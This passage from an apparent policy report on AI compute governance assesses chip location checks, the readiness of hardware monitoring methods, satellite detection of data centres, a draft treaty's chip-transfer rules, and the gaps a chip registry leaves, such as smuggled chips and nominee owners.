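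The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, which is only about as many as one cluster like the example. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool relies on signed messages that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, so a cluster of H100s could not use them. It also cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that timing signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia, but not which of two neighbouring data centres holds it. The check would also miss a new customer or a guarantor's takeover of a lease, because neither moves the chips.

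### What is usable now and what needs development

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates the readiness of 20 methods. The table shows those most relevant to a cluster report.

| Rating | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, analysis of trade data |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registry, location checks in software, customer checks across providers |
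| Needs research and development | Counters on the chip that securely measure its operations, cryptographic proof of a training run |

These ratings are encouraging for a domestic reporting rule because the reconciliation above needs only the methods in the first row and serial numbers, which suppliers already have. A registry would mainly save officials from collecting those numbers again for each inquiry.

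Secure counters would measure the computing itself, which the other records do not. H100s already count their operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. A government that waited for secure counters would not have this check on most clusters until the early 2030s.

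Ansari's paper rates methods mostly by whether somebody could build them and says less about how often they would be wrong. It does note that no published study gives a false-positive rate for detecting training runs from power use.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents by their figures, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site that large needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size, whereas the cooling for a 1-megawatt site looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. The exact limit is uncertain because the evidence for it comes from one experiment, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

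The example cluster is far above the limit, but under the same assumptions, a smaller site with 10,000 H100s could use 90 days to complete a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. Power records would not reliably identify such a site either, because bitcoin mines and some factories also draw 10 megawatts around the clock.

Ownership records cover more chips than satellites do, but they are less useful for locating buildings. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's estimates, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million that Epoch AI traced to a named company. They expect further work to trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is still many chips, though they are probably spread among many companies. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will become impractical sooner than monitoring known sites or tracking new production.

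### Chip transfers under the proposed agreement

The strictest detailed plan for tracking chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted the plan as a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

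Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility declared to the coalition. Each country would have 120 days to compile a register of these chips, including their locations and any serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. The country would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip, even within its borders. The coalition's technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. Emergency transfers could go ahead first and be checked afterwards. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction.

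The technical body would normally approve chip sales within and between member countries and refuse sales to anyone outside. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China, even between members. Scher and colleagues explain that this rule is stricter because chips last only a few years, while a country could join, buy equipment to build its own factories and then leave.

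If Bank U repossessed SPV C's chips and found a buyer in another American state, the United States would give notice, and the sale would probably go through after two weeks. A sale to a buyer in a country outside the coalition would probably be refused. The bank would need approval even to sell the chips without moving them, because the draft covers sales as well as transfers. The draft is less clear about a repossession or a new lease that leaves the chips in place, since it doesn't define "transfer" and the register doesn't have to name owners, lenders or users.

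That gap would matter less under the treaty than under a reporting rule. Inspectors would continuously monitor how the chips were used, and nobody would be allowed to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The example cluster's 90-day run would use about 370 times that limit, whoever owned the chips. A domestic regulator without inspectors in every building depends much more on knowing whom to contact, so it needs notice of such changes even when no chip moves.

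### What an accurate registry leaves out

A registry entry for the example cluster would look the same whether the lab was answering customers' questions or training a model above a legal threshold. An official would need the neocloud's usage records to tell the difference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that recognised AI training from power, network and chip activity with 95 per cent accuracy. Nobody has systematically tested the software against users who try to disguise their work, so officials should use its results as grounds for further questions, not for a penalty.

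At the start, the registry's largest gap is older chips. Barnett thinks tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. A law could require operators to register the chips they already have, and most large operators would probably comply because their suppliers and lenders hold matching records. Smuggled chips may have no such records. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, nearly four times the number in the example cluster.

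An incomplete registry can still be useful. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* points out that spreading a training run across many sites is less efficient, so the developer needs more chips in total. The larger the share of chips in the registry, the harder it is to gather enough unregistered ones. The paper says that only large-scale smuggling or manufacturing could supply them.

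A registry can also be accurate and still name a nominee. According to the specimen report, SPV C belongs to the neocloud's founder. If the founder held the shares on behalf of someone else, all 40,000 serial numbers would still match, the electricity reading would fit, and SPV C would have legal title.
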